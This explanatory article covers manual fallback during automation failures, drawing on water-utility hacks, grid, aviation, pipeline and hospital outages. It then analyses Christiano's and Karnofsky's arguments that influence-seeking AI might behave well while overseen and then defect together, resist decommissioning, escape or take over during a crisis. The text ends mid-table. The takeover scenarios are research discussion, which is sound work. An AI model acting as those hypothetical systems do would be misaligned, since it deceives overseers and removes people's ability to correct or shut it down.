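# Loss of manual fallback and recovery from simultaneous automation failure

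## What are manual fallback and unrecoverable failure?

Manual fallback is the ability of people to keep a service running, perhaps at lower output, when its automation stops working. Water works, power grids, warehouses and payment systems rely on computers for tasks that staff once did by hand. Once the computers do a task reliably, the old skills, procedures and equipment tend to disappear. That is usually a sensible trade, but it looks worse if many automated systems fail at about the same time, which is called correlated automation failure. Some writers on AI risk, including Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, think people might be unable to recover from such a failure. Whether they are right depends partly on facts about pumps, spare parts and stored food, so a small water works is a reasonable place to begin.

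A small-town water system typically pumps water from a well, treats it and lifts it into a tower, and gravity then pushes it to people's taps. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) open the valves and dose the chemicals, according to a former city technology chief interviewed in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026). When a sensor shows the tower running low, a PLC starts the well pump. A second layer of software, called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), gathers the readings, raises alarms and lets an operator change settings from a desk or from home. Wells, pumps and towers each have their own computer system, sensors and monitoring, according to *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (University of Minnesota Water Resources Center, 2026).

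Braham, Minnesota, a city of about 1,700 people, lost the controls for its water system on 27 July 2026. According to the city's statement in MPR News' *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems* (2026), attackers shut them down, which stopped the well and the treatment plant but did not harm the physical plant or the water. The mayor told MPR News that the plant still had power but no controls to direct the water. For a time the city could supply only the water in its tower, according to Stengle and Tucker's *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (2026), and it asked residents to use less.

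Accounts of the recovery differ slightly. McLaughlin reports that workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow in a couple of hours. ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026), citing CBS News, says staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. Manual operation may therefore have been only part of the recovery. A week later, though, the city was still keeping the plant off the internet and staff were running it manually.

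### What it takes to run a plant by hand

Manual fallback first requires people in the right place. Braham's public works department has two people, and with the plant offline, they have to be inside it to change anything. In Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, ASIS International reported compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewer lift stations (the pumps that raise sewage to a higher pipe), and the city moved to manual operation. Automation lets a few staff look after many sites at once, but without it somebody has to drive between them.

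Those people also need to know what to do. *Back to Basics*, a webinar by a University of Florida trainer (Trygar, 2022), listed 21 preparations for losing a SCADA system. Some are very basic, such as being able to find the water level in a tank from a pressure gauge. Each pound per square inch corresponds to 2.31 feet of water, so a reading of 50 means the water level is about 115 feet above the gauge. Trygar warned that operators at utilities that have long relied on SCADA may have grown complacent or may not know what manual operation is. This is deskilling, in which a person or workforce loses the ability to do a task because automation does it.

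Written procedures can make up for some of that loss. Trygar wanted them simple enough for a new hire alone on shift to follow, with paper copies in several places. While the plant is working well, staff should also record which pumps run, how fast the chemicals feed, how far each valve opens, and how these settings change with demand over the day. Someone setting the valves by hand can then copy known good settings instead of working them out.

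None of this helps if the equipment cannot be operated by hand. A pump motor often has a switch with positions for hand, off and automatic. Trygar advised making sure that the "hand" position connects directly to the motor's relay, bypassing the controller. Otherwise, manual mode fails when the controller does. Some regulators legally require manual operation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Automatic Equipment* allows equipment to shut down a treatment process automatically only if restart is manual, with an exception for plants that treat only groundwater in processes closed to contamination.

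Utilities also need spare parts and a way to communicate. Trygar recommended keeping spare controllers and a copy of their programming, along with current contacts for vendors and neighbouring utilities. Those contacts are of little use if the phones rely on the network that has failed. EPA, the US environmental regulator, asked water utilities to practise with little or no remote access, email or internet telephony in a national drill on 8 July 2026, less than three weeks before the attack on Braham.

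Trygar's two stories about towns with disguised names show how widely outcomes can differ. At "X-Ray", lightning wrecked the switchgear and the SCADA system while the newest operator was alone on shift. The operator followed the written procedures and maintained pressure and chemical feeds. At "Zulu City", a large wastewater plant, a SCADA motherboard failed at about five in the afternoon. The control-room screens froze showing normal operation, the controller went dormant and all the operating equipment stopped. Operators on two successive shifts skipped their rounds. At six the next morning, a trainee arrived and asked why the plant smelled so bad and was so quiet. The plant took more than three days to recover. These are teaching stories chosen for contrast, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate.

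The July 2026 attacks are better evidence because nobody selected the victims to make a point about manual operation. The harm to a utility depended partly on whether it could switch to manual operation, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). South St. Paul, Plymouth and Maple Plain said they had maintained normal service using contingency or manual procedures. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, reported that attacks elsewhere led to boil-water notices and sustained manual operation. The public record lacks a figure for manual throughput, the share of normal output that people can deliver without the automation.

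### Ordinary automation and AI that makes decisions

Nothing in Braham's outage required AI. This kind of controller follows rules that a person wrote, such as starting the pump when the water in the tower falls below a set level. Scheduling software in a warehouse or rail yard is more complex, but it also mostly follows a procedure that a person specified.

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Australia's national science agency, distinguishes frontier AI from this narrower kind. It defines frontier AI as AI that can adapt in context, reason across different kinds of information, use external tools and support workflows that may alter operational decisions. In its hypothetical example, a grid operator has an AI assistant that draws on manuals and incident records. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, the assistant recommends a plausible but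 unsafe switching action, and an operator short of time accepts it.

The distinction matters for manual fallback because a controller replaces the work of watching and adjusting equipment, and staff can print its settings. A system that decides what the settings should be replaces judgement, which may be impossible to write down. People would have to relearn how to choose the settings as well as how to apply them by hand. An AI system might also act against the people trying to take over, which a broken controller cannot do.

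Most current evidence concerns ordinary automation. It is relevant to AI because restarting a pump takes the same physical work whatever stopped it. But it probably understates how hard recovery would be where AI has also taken over the decisions.

### How many systems can fail together

A correlated automation failure can come from a shared cause, from a disturbance that spreads, or from joint action by AI systems. The outages in Braham and Plymouth, Minnesota, are an example of a shared cause. The two cities do not depend on each other for water, and neither outage caused the other. This was a common-mode failure, in which several systems fail because they share a weakness.

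The FBI and EPA had observed the attacks only on two series of one manufacturer's controllers, in installations open to the internet. Attackers changed the devices' network addresses and passwords, so operators could no longer monitor the equipment, and in some cases it stopped working. The agencies added that outside contractors had given several victims similar network setups, so an attack that worked on one could work on the others. Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents. CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed water-sector systems targeted in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). Many of those systems never lost service.

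AI could increase this kind of exposure. Thapa and colleagues point out that organisations that seem independent may rely on the same model, data sources, cloud provider or update channel, so a compromise of any of these could affect them all. For example, a hundred utilities with different pumps and staff would still share a weakness if they all took advice from one model.

A cascade, by contrast, is a failure that spreads because one system depends on another. For example, a power cut stops the pumps, the hospital loses water, and the operating theatres close, even though the hospital's equipment may have no flaw. The two mechanisms can combine when a shared weakness disables many systems at once and cascades spread the damage to others without that weakness.

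How fast a cascade moves depends on how tightly the parts of the system are coupled. In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow defined tight coupling as having no slack, buffer or give between one item and the next. A tightly coupled process allows no delays, a single order of steps and only one method of reaching the goal, while a loosely coupled process is flexible in all three respects.

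Braham's tower is slack in this sense. The taps kept running after the pump stopped, so the fault at the plant had not yet affected residents. Many modern efficiency gains come from removing this kind of slack, for instance by holding less stock because deliveries are reliable.

In Perrow's comparison, loosely coupled systems often have buffers and substitutes that happen to be available, while tightly coupled systems have only those that somebody deliberately designed in. An operator at a tightly coupled plant therefore cannot count on improvising a manual fallback, and needs a working hand switch to be there already.

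### Three meanings of "unrecoverable"

Writers use "unrecoverable" for at least three outcomes, and a good deal of apparent disagreement comes from mixing them up.

A failure can be unrecoverable in three ways. First, services may return too late to prevent mass death. For example, the grid might come back after a year and industrial society resume, but only after a large part of the population has died. Second, industrial society may never return because the survivors, perhaps a large number of people, permanently lack the means to rebuild it. Third, people may survive and the services may run perfectly well, but people cannot regain control of them.

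Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a related distinction between human extinction, irreversible civilisational collapse and permanent disempowerment. Mass death followed by rebuilding is none of the three. They note that a catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction if some people survived, and they treat severity and recoverability as separate questions. Two writers can therefore both be right about the same event if one says that humanity would recover, meaning that it would rebuild, and the other calls the failure unrecoverable, referring to the death toll.

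Each meaning also needs its own evidence. Showing that help would come too late requires knowing how long repairs take and how long people can survive without them. Permanent collapse is a much stronger claim, and anyone who predicts it has to explain what would stop the survivors from rebuilding over generations. As Sienicki and Sienicki argue, failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible, and recovery need not recreate today's institutions or technologies.

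People may lose control without any outage. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a possible future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have no realistic way to change how AI systems run things. They do not count dependence or temporary delegation alone as disempowerment. Manual fallback matters here because people who could run the water supply and power grid themselves have a credible way to take back control of them.

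### Restart time and endurance time

A service recovers in time to avoid mass death if its restart time is shorter than the endurance time of the people and equipment that depend on it. Restart time is how long it takes to bring a stopped system back to a useful level of service. Endurance time is how long people or equipment can last on stocks, batteries and reserves after a supply stops.

Braham had more than enough stored water to cover the outage. Its tower usually holds about two days of drinking water, according to ASIS International, and the restart took 90 minutes. If the repair had taken three days, the city would have needed water from somewhere else, even with the same pump and the same attack.

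Water regulation already contains a version of the test. *Unattended water treatment plant operation* (Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources, 2010) allows a plant to run remotely or under SCADA only if the distribution system stores enough water to last while people respond to a problem and resolve it. If an unattended plant treats for acute contaminants, the department also requires a manual override for every function, battery backup for the controls and a daily visit by an operator.

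Manual fallback can improve both sides of the comparison. It shortens the restart, as it may have in Braham, and partial output stretches the stock. Suppose a tower holds *S* days of normal use, residents cut their use to a share *d* of normal, and staff working by hand deliver a share *m* of normal output. The tower then lasts

*S* / (*d* − *m*) days,

as long as *d* is larger than *m*. Take a two-day tower with invented figures for the rest. With normal use and no manual output it lasts two days. If residents cut back to 70 per cent and staff manage 50 per cent, it lasts ten. If staff can match the reduced demand, the tower never empties, and the repair can take as long as it takes. This is why a modest manual throughput can be worth so much, and why asking people to save water was a sensible first move.

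The sum treats a town as one customer, but some customers can go without service for longer than others. A dialysis clinic may last only hours while a household can last days, so a restart that comes in time for most people can still be too late for some.

Restart times tend to grow when many systems fail together. Braham had electricity, working phones and help from the state government. Trygar's advice to call the vendor or a neighbouring utility is good when one plant is down. But if thirty towns each need a day's work from the same repair crew, and each has a water tower that lasts two days, the crew reaches only two towns before the towers run dry, and the last waits a month. Each plant is no more damaged than if it had failed alone, but the repairs have to queue. A queue for spare controllers would have the same effect. Restarting is even harder in a circular dependency, where each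 system needs another to be running before it can start, as when a power station needs communications and the communications need power. Grid engineers plan for part of this problem with a black start, a restart from generators that need no outside electricity.

Endurance times shrink for related reasons. When a town's water tower runs dry, residents normally still have water to drink, because lorries bring bottled water and the next town still has a supply. These outside sources greatly extend how long people can last, but if the fuel pumps, warehouses and neighbouring water works have stopped too, residents have only the water in the tower and whatever they have stored at home. Residents who hear that the whole region is down may also fill every bath and bucket they own, which pushes *d* above one and drains the tower faster. Standby generators that could run for weeks with regular deliveries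 have only the fuel in their tanks.

The July attacks tested very little of this. They hit many water systems through the same weakness, but power, roads, shops and phones around Braham kept working, and the repair took 90 minutes, far less time than the water in the tower would have lasted.

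## How does the argument about AI and correlated failure run?

When a water plant loses its controllers, the problem ends once staff get the pump running again. In the second half of *What failure looks like* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong, Paul Christiano argues that a much wider failure might not end that way.

Christiano wanted to replace the stereotype of one malicious AI that surprises its makers and overpowers everyone. In his post, many AI systems do ordinary work across the economy before anything goes badly wrong. The post also assumes that people haven't solved "intent alignment", the problem of building AI that tries to do what its makers want. Part I describes a slow decline, in which AI pursues goals that are easy to measure, such as lower reported crime, and people lose control over where society is going. Part II, which ends more abruptly, covers correlated automation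 failure.

### From useful systems to a sudden break

Training an AI system involves trying a huge number of ways of behaving and keeping those that score well. Christiano argues that if this process produces a system that seeks influence, that system would score well too, because doing a job well is a good way to gain influence.

Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. They could be common, because many different goals would give a system reason to seek influence, while few would match what its makers intended. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. On balance, Christiano found it very plausible that ordinary training would produce influence-seeking, and possible but less likely that it would do so almost every time, even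 if developers tried hard to prevent it.

Such systems are hard to screen out because a company that gives more responsibility to systems that seem well behaved rewards the appearance of good behavior. Monitoring helps only while the monitor understands more than the system it watches. Once AI can outthink people, the monitors have to be AI as well, and they may have the same flaw.

For a long time, influence-seeking systems look fine because they provide useful services, give sensible policy advice and make money for their owners. Occasionally one fails badly. Christiano imagines an automated company that steals the money it handles, and a law-enforcement system that starts seizing resources when officials try to decommission it. But if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to prompt a larger response.

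Christiano writes that eventually "we could not recover from a correlated automation failure." Until then, a system that turns on people can expect them to stop it and carry on. Once recovery is impossible, an influence-seeking system has more to gain from controlling what follows a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate, so its behaviour changes.

Christiano expects the break to come during a war, natural disaster, serious cyberattack or other period of vulnerability. One reason is that a society that can usually recover might be unable to at such a time. War, for example, occupies repair crews and destroys spare parts, so systems take longer to restart. It also runs down stocks of food and fuel, so people can't last as long without those systems.

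The crisis also triggers the first failures, as a few automated systems meet conditions unlike those in their training and go wrong. Their failures make conditions stranger for other systems, which fail in turn, and frightened people make mistakes of their own. In this cascade, unfamiliar conditions spread along with the loss of power or water.

After a correlated failure, the influence-seeking systems remain, and people probably cannot get rid of them. Christiano sees this as the main difference from an ordinary industrial accident or a war. He also allows that the same outcome could come about more quietly, with military leaders giving an order one day and nothing happening.

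### The argument as premises

Written out, the argument has seven premises. Some concern what AI systems would be motivated to do, and others concern whether people could recover.

1. Motives: training produces some AI systems that seek influence, and people cannot reliably find or remove them.
2. Motives: while people could still recover from a failure, these systems do their jobs well, because that gains them more influence than misbehaving would.
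3. Recovery: people hand over so much work to AI systems that they eventually could not recover if many of those systems failed together.
4. Motives: influence-seeking systems then expect to gain more from a catastrophe than from carrying on as before.
5. Recovery: a war, disaster or cyberattack weakens people's ability to recover and starts a cascade of failures.
6. Motives: enough influence-seeking systems turn on people at about the same time that the remaining systems cannot stop them.
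7. Recovery: people cannot get rid of the influence-seeking systems afterwards, so they never regain control.

Premise 6 is only implicit in the post, and much of the later discussion is about it. Christiano gives surprisingly little support for premise 3. He says it is hard to see how unaided people could withstand such a failure without a large and perhaps very expensive effort to depend less on brittle machines, but he does not say which services would stop, how long they would stay down or how much people could do by hand.

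Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made a similar complaint in a comment around 2020. Ngo had gone back to the post for examples and found it vague. It didn't distinguish recoverable shocks from irrecoverable ones. Ngo asked whether AI would need to control the military for a failure to be irrecoverable, or whether basic infrastructure would be enough. Ngo also asked how well AI systems would need to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time, and came away with less confidence in the scenario.

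Christiano seems to regard premise 3 as the easy part of the argument. During a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, an audience member suggested that losing the power grid would already kill a large fraction of humanity. Christiano found that plausible and added that one could imagine a failure of all cars being enough to kill everyone. To Christiano, the striking claim was that AI systems might want to take over. But Christiano also thought that if every system trained with deep learning (the method behind modern AI) had turned on people at the time of the talk, "we'd probably be OK". On that view, people had not yet reached the point described in premise 3 but were moving towards it.

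Premise 4 depends on premise 3, or at least on what AI systems believe about it. If people can visibly run the water, power and food supply without AI, an influence-seeking system has less to gain from causing a catastrophe. Manual fallback may therefore affect the system's behaviour even if nobody ever has to use it. A system could also misjudge whether people can manage without AI and act too early, while they can still respond. A LessWrong user called niplav raised this possibility in a review of the post, suggesting that each system has some incentive to move before its rivals do and that early attempts would give people a chance to act.

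### Broken machines and capable opponents

A disaster could follow from premises 3 and 5 alone, even if no AI system had goals of its own. A shock would push many automated systems outside the conditions they can handle, the systems would fail, and people would be unable to restart essential services in time.

This accidental version is much older than modern AI. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, and a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, light and conversation. Each person who tends the Machine knows a small part of it, and nobody understands the whole. Its first faults are annoyances, such as flaws in the piped music, which people complain about and then get used to. The apparatus for mending the Machine also needs mending, which is a circular dependency, and eventually everything stops. The people underground die because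 they have lost the ability to live without the Machine, not because it planned to harm them. Others survive on the surface.

An accidental failure leaves only broken machines, so people recover if they can survive until the machines are repaired. If they can't, many may die, but the survivors are free to rebuild.

If AI systems cause the failure deliberately, staff also face capable opponents during recovery. The systems might hide, recruit people, corrupt repairs or threaten further damage, so staff could fail even with every part they need. But services might suffer less. An AI system that runs on electricity has a reason to keep some of the grid working, and it might offer to restore the rest in exchange for more authority. People could therefore fail to regain control even where the power stays on.

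Early in a crisis, people may have trouble telling whether automated systems have failed or AI systems are acting against them. Christiano says that the immediate effects of the second might look like any other breakdown of a complex system, or like a conflict between people, since many people would probably sympathise with the AI systems. The right response depends on which it is, because restoring a clean backup is a sensible way to repair a failed controller, but if the model itself is the opponent, it would bring the same opponent back.

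The post doesn't clearly separate the two versions, and at least some readers took it to mean the wrong one. The researcher Carl Shulman complained in the comments that Christiano's phrasing hid the role of military force. Shulman cited as an example a Vox article that described a breakdown caused by people's reliance on failing systems, after which persuasive machines would still be giving advice. Christiano agreed that Vox had misread Part II and that "lots of obvious destruction" had been an understatement. Christiano had meant "influence" to include control of the military, but expected failure to come before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, because there would be easier ways for people to lose than in a clean war.

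### Would the systems turn at the same time?

Ngo's best-known objection, from an earlier comment, concerns premises 4 and 6. Ngo argued that the most influential systems also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another and strengthen society's safeguards. Ngo compared them to world leaders. The world might not recover if every leader launched a coup at once, but that doesn't make simultaneous coups likely. The leaders would need strong ways to coordinate, and commitments that still held after the catastrophe.

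Wei Dai, a computer engineer and regular commenter on AI risk, replied that influence-seeking systems might expect people to coordinate eventually and take back what they had lost, which would make waiting risky too. A catastrophe could also let the systems seize resources, or lead desperate people to give them more power in return for help. On coordination, Wei Dai pointed to China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders became warlords without especially strong agreement among themselves. Wei Dai thought world leaders refrain from coups today mainly because they can't see what they would gain.

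Chinese history supports part of this reply. China's first president, the general Yuan Shikai, died soon after trying to restore the monarchy, and according to *A Tale of Two Warlords*, warlords then quickly divided the country into nearly independent states. A single shock changed the incentives of many commanders at once. But the warlords fought one another, and China eventually had a central government again. The case is decent evidence that armed subordinates can defect together without a plan, but much weaker evidence that the result is permanent.

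Ngo answered that the key question was whether a group of systems could cause a catastrophe, and benefit from it, while other systems opposed them. That looked difficult if each system had about as much power as a company does now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. Ngo thought AI would probably cross that threshold at some point if alignment remained unsolved, but was very unsure. It would depend partly on how many powerful systems were mostly aligned and whether attack or defence had the advantage. Wei Dai also noted that systems confident of gaining control anyway might never cause a catastrophe, but that their gaining control would be almost as bad for people in the long run.

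Christiano didn't join that thread, but the later talk contains a fairly direct answer to Ngo. It describes two stable situations. In one, people are basically in control, and an AI system that misbehaves can expect other AI systems to crush it. In the other, each system expects the rest to join in if it misbehaves, so it doesn't fear them. A war could move the world from the first situation to the second by making misbehaviour harder to notice and correct. Each system that then defects makes success look more likely to those still deciding.

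A little algebra shows where Ngo, Wei Dai and Christiano differ. Suppose an AI system would gain *G* from a successful takeover and lose *L* from a failed one, both measured against carrying on with its job. If it thinks a takeover would succeed with probability *p*, joining is worthwhile when

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If the system would lose four times as much from failure (*L*) as it would gain from success (*G*), it joins only when it thinks the probability of success (*p*) is above 80 per cent. Ngo argues that the most influential systems have a large *L* and a small *G*, so they should be the last to join. Wei Dai argues that *L* shrinks if people are about to take the system's influence away anyway. Christiano argues that *p* depends on who has already joined, so a few systems with low thresholds can bring in others with higher ones. Manual fallback lowers *p* for every system.

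This could happen without the systems exchanging messages. Christiano suggests that the most capable ones might share a flaw in their motives because developers trained them in similar ways, which would be a common-mode failure. Developers' responses to early incidents could make the problem worse. If an AI system wrecks a server and developers train its successors never to do that, the successors may learn to behave well, or they may learn that only a much larger attempt is worth making. Christiano did not know which was more likely. He put the probability of outcomes of this general kind at "tens of percent" and did not consider them very likely.

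### Karnofsky's version

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI systems could defeat humanity if they coordinated against it, even if they were not much cleverer than people. He leaves the question of why they might do so to other essays.

Most of the argument is about how many copies of an AI system could run at once. Karnofsky assumes that training the first such system takes about 10³⁰ computer operations and that running it takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The training computation would therefore be enough to run the system for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years. This means the computers used for training could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Those copies could earn money to rent more computers and research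 how to run more copies on the same hardware.

In Karnofsky's scenario, AI systems gain access by spreading through the economy. Companies use them because they are profitable, and the systems end up helping to make high-level decisions and perhaps operating vehicles, robots and military drones. They mostly behave while their numbers grow, as people planning a revolt might, and the scattered incidents that do occur aren't enough to make the world give up AI. To win, they also need somewhere safe from being shut down, which they might get by recruiting human allies or hacking the companies that run them. Karnofsky refers readers to Christiano's post for more detail.

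The essay does not discuss restarting the economy. Karnofsky mentions that people who shut down misbehaving systems might then struggle to get much use out of their servers and robots, but he presents this as an advantage for the AI side in a contest over resources. Somebody would also have to keep food deliveries and water treatment going at that point, and the essay does not cover who would do it, how much they could manage or in what order services would come back.

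Karnofsky also calls civilisation "pretty robust", because it has come through world wars and dramatic changes in how people live without seeming to come close to collapse. This is reasonable evidence about shocks like those of the past century, but it is less reassuring about correlated automation failure, because the people who rebuilt after those wars still knew how to do the work.

Karnofsky's conclusion doesn't need premise 3, though. If AI systems could overpower people by force, they could do so even if every waterworks had a hand switch and a trained crew. He also argues that restricting AI to a tiny share of the world's computers would not remove the danger, since a single escaped system could make money, rent servers and copy itself. Christiano's argument can work with less powerful AI, because it relies partly on people's dependence on AI rather than on force alone. Evidence about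 manual fallback, such as whether pumps can be run by hand and spare parts are available, therefore matters more to his argument than to Karnofsky's.

### What Christiano was saying in 2026

Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, has become more worried about the near term. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he put the risk of AI taking over within a year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He estimated the chance of superintelligence in that time at about one in three if developers did not slow down.

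Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes Christiano's definition of takeover from a lecture in Toronto the same month. Under this definition, AI systems would be in control, and anyone who wanted to stop them, even a president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. This is the loss-of-control meaning of "unrecoverable". Christiano added that many people might die during the transition, or shortly afterwards "if we were unable to maintain a habitable environment". This last possibility comes closest to the question of whether people could keep essential services running.

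The route to takeover has changed more than the definition. Häggström's summary of the interview in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) describes a scenario in which a group of AI agents inside an AI company gains effective control of it and copies itself to the outside world. Billions of copies then take over internet-based infrastructure and overthrow the US government. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano's main short-term worry, that AI companies are automating AI research, which could make their systems much more capable very quickly.

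This is partly consistent with the 2019 post, which said that broad deployment became less likely the faster AI improved. With fast enough progress, it said, Christiano's expectations would look more like the stereotype, with the same basic problem arising inside a laboratory. In that case, a takeover would not require decades of deskilling to make people dependent on AI first. A town that could run its water plant by hand and offline might still keep its taps running, but that would do much less to prevent the takeover.

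## How much work can people do by hand when automation stops?

Neither Christiano's post nor the reports from Braham give a figure for manual work, but several larger organisations have lost automated systems and published enough detail for a rough estimate. Their manual throughput ranged from almost none of their normal volume to nearly all of it, so an average would mean little. The differences depended mostly on what people had to do by hand.

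### Closing breakers and typing flight plans

On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened the breakers (large switches) at more than 50 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from a US programme on protecting industrial equipment. LMU's *Ukraine Power Grid* (2026), a set of notes on industrial security, describes how the attackers also tried to prevent recovery by wiping workstations, corrupting network converters and flooding call centres with fake calls. Crews therefore travelled to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Power came back within one to six hours, but the computer systems took months to recover fully.

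Once the crews had finished, manual operation delivered close to 100 per cent of the normal electricity supply. Each substation served at most about 4,500 affected customers, so a single trip could restore electricity to a small town. After that, the electricity flowed without staff having to serve each customer individually.

The UK's air traffic company, NATS, had a much harder job on 28 August 2023. Airlines file a plan for each flight, and a NATS system works out which part of the route crosses UK airspace and passes the details to controllers. One plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, contained the code DVL for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, but the software read it as Deauville in France, which has the same code. The flight therefore seemed to leave UK airspace before entering it, and the system shut itself down to avoid giving controllers bad data. The backup ran the same software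 and failed in the same way, which is called a common-mode failure. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes it in detail.

Staff then had to type in the plans. The system processes about 800 plans in a typical busy hour, but staff could enter about 60, or 7.5 per cent. NATS had seven terminals at its main centre, because staff normally used them only to correct the few plans that the software rejected. A second centre also had terminals, but nobody there was trained to enter a full plan. If all seven terminals were busy, each handled a plan roughly every seven minutes, so NATS would have needed about 93 terminals to keep up.

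The controllers' own system held flight data for the next four hours, so NATS could keep operating for a time. But the stored data grew less accurate as aircraft changed speed, height or route, so most of the data staff typed in was for flights already in the air. NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, to 60 from 12:20 and to 30 from 13:00. These limits did not cover long-haul flights from outside Europe and its neighbours, so total traffic fell less steeply than the limits did. By 15:24 engineers had repaired the system and NATS began to ease the limits, lifting the last at 18:03.

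Manual fallback kept people safe here but fell far short of keeping the service running. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result of the failure, but more than 700,000 passengers had their flights delayed or cancelled, and some did not get home until the end of the week.

### Colonial Pipeline

Colonial Pipeline carries close to half the US East Coast's fuel. On 7 May 2021 the company found ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, on its business computers. It did not know whether the attackers had also reached the pipeline's controls, so it shut the whole line down.

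Shippers received about 41 million gallons of fuel between the shutdown and the afternoon of 11 May, according to Colonial Pipeline's *Media Statement Update*. Staff ran several smaller branch lines by hand and, for a limited period, one main line from North Carolina to Maryland. The company normally moves about 100 million gallons a day, so deliveries over those four and a half days were about 9 per cent of normal. At the more recent flow of over 2.5 million barrels a day reported in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Colonial Pipeline restarts largest U.S. fuel conduit after brief system-wide outage* (2025), the same amount would take only about nine hours. Colonial did not say how much of the fuel moved under manual control, so people delivered at most about 9 per cent of the normal volume by hand.

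The partial service that Colonial ran by hand may understate what its staff could have done. At a June 2021 hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), a senator asked Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, about manual operation. Blount said the company had discussed running the whole system by hand and decided that repairing the critical computers would be quicker. He said of the people who used to run such infrastructure manually that "they are retiring or they are gone". Colonial still had the last few of that generation, and Blount credited them with making the partial service possible.

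People also did manual work that didn't move fuel. Field staff read gauges so that the company could keep the pipe under pressure and restart it faster. Others drove more than 29,000 miles along the 5,500-mile pipeline, looking for physical damage. Colonial restarted the line on 12 May, and flow was back to normal by 17 May.

### Factories that ran and factories that stopped

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, offers the best comparison because a cyberattack in March 2019 hit computers across all its businesses worldwide in the same week. Norsk Hydro's *Cyber attack* reports that smelting, rolling, alumina and energy operations stayed close to normal, though staff needed laborious manual procedures to achieve this.

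Extruded Solutions, which turns aluminium ingots into parts for carmakers and builders, did much worse. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that it ran at 50 per cent of capacity in the first few days. A week after the attack, most of the business had reached 70 to 80 per cent, but one unit, Building Systems, was almost at a standstill, according to Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 26* (2019). Two days later, Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28* reported that Building Systems was running at 40 to 50 per cent, up from 20 per cent the day before, and the other extrusion units at 80 to 85 per cent.

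A jump that large in a day probably came partly from repaired computers. Hydro was restoring its systems throughout, so the later figures mix manual work with returning automation, and the 50 per cent from the first few days is likely a better guide to what people managed by hand. Even that figure is somewhat uncertain, because Hydro had shut the plants after the attack and was still restarting them. Process Engineering's *Hydro says business on course after cyber-attack* (2019) reports that five weeks in, the extrusion business was making about 85 per cent of its normal output with the help of workarounds, and that output still varied between plants.

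Stryker, a US maker of medical devices, seems to have managed almost no work by hand. An attack on 11 March 2026 disrupted its Microsoft systems around the world and shut down ordering, shipping and manufacturing for weeks, Healthcare Dive reported. Stryker's chief executive told investors that it "couldn't make product for almost three weeks", according to MarketBeat. Damage to office software can evidently stop a factory completely, even if the machines on the factory floor are untouched.

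### Nine days on paper

The University of Mississippi Medical Center, which runs seven hospitals and 35 clinics, found ransomware in its systems on 19 February 2026. It lost its electronic health records and phones and closed all its clinics, according to Michigan Public's *Mississippi health system shuts down clinics statewide after ransomware attack* (2026). The hospitals and emergency departments stayed open. Staff there worked from paper charts for nine days, without Wi-Fi or phone lines, and delayed about 650 operations, according to Our Tupelo's *UMMC revenue tumbled after February cyberattack*. Normal operations resumed on 2 March.

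The centre has not published a figure for manual throughput, but its revenue provides a rough estimate. News From The States reported that February revenue was about 20 per cent below budget, which equals 5.6 days of budgeted revenue in a 28-day month. The attack affected the last ten days of the month. If the whole shortfall came from those days, the centre earned about 44 per cent of its budgeted revenue during them.

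Revenue is a poor measure of care because a late bill and a cancelled operation both show up as missing revenue. It also weights routine appointments and emergencies by price, and the hospitals deliberately kept treating emergencies. Still, the share of care they kept providing was probably closer to half than to a tenth or nine-tenths.

The table sets these cases side by side. "Output" means whatever the organisation normally delivers, so the percentages are only loosely comparable.

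| Case | What failed | What people did instead | Output as a share of normal | How long | Help or slack from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian distributors, 2015 | Remote control of over 50 substations | Travelled to sites and closed breakers | Close to 100% once crews had finished | 1–6 hours without power; months to restore computers | Electricity from the rest of the grid |
| Norsk Hydro, smelting and rolling, 2019 | Company-wide computers | Ran more of the process by hand | Close to normal | At least nine days | Outside computer experts |
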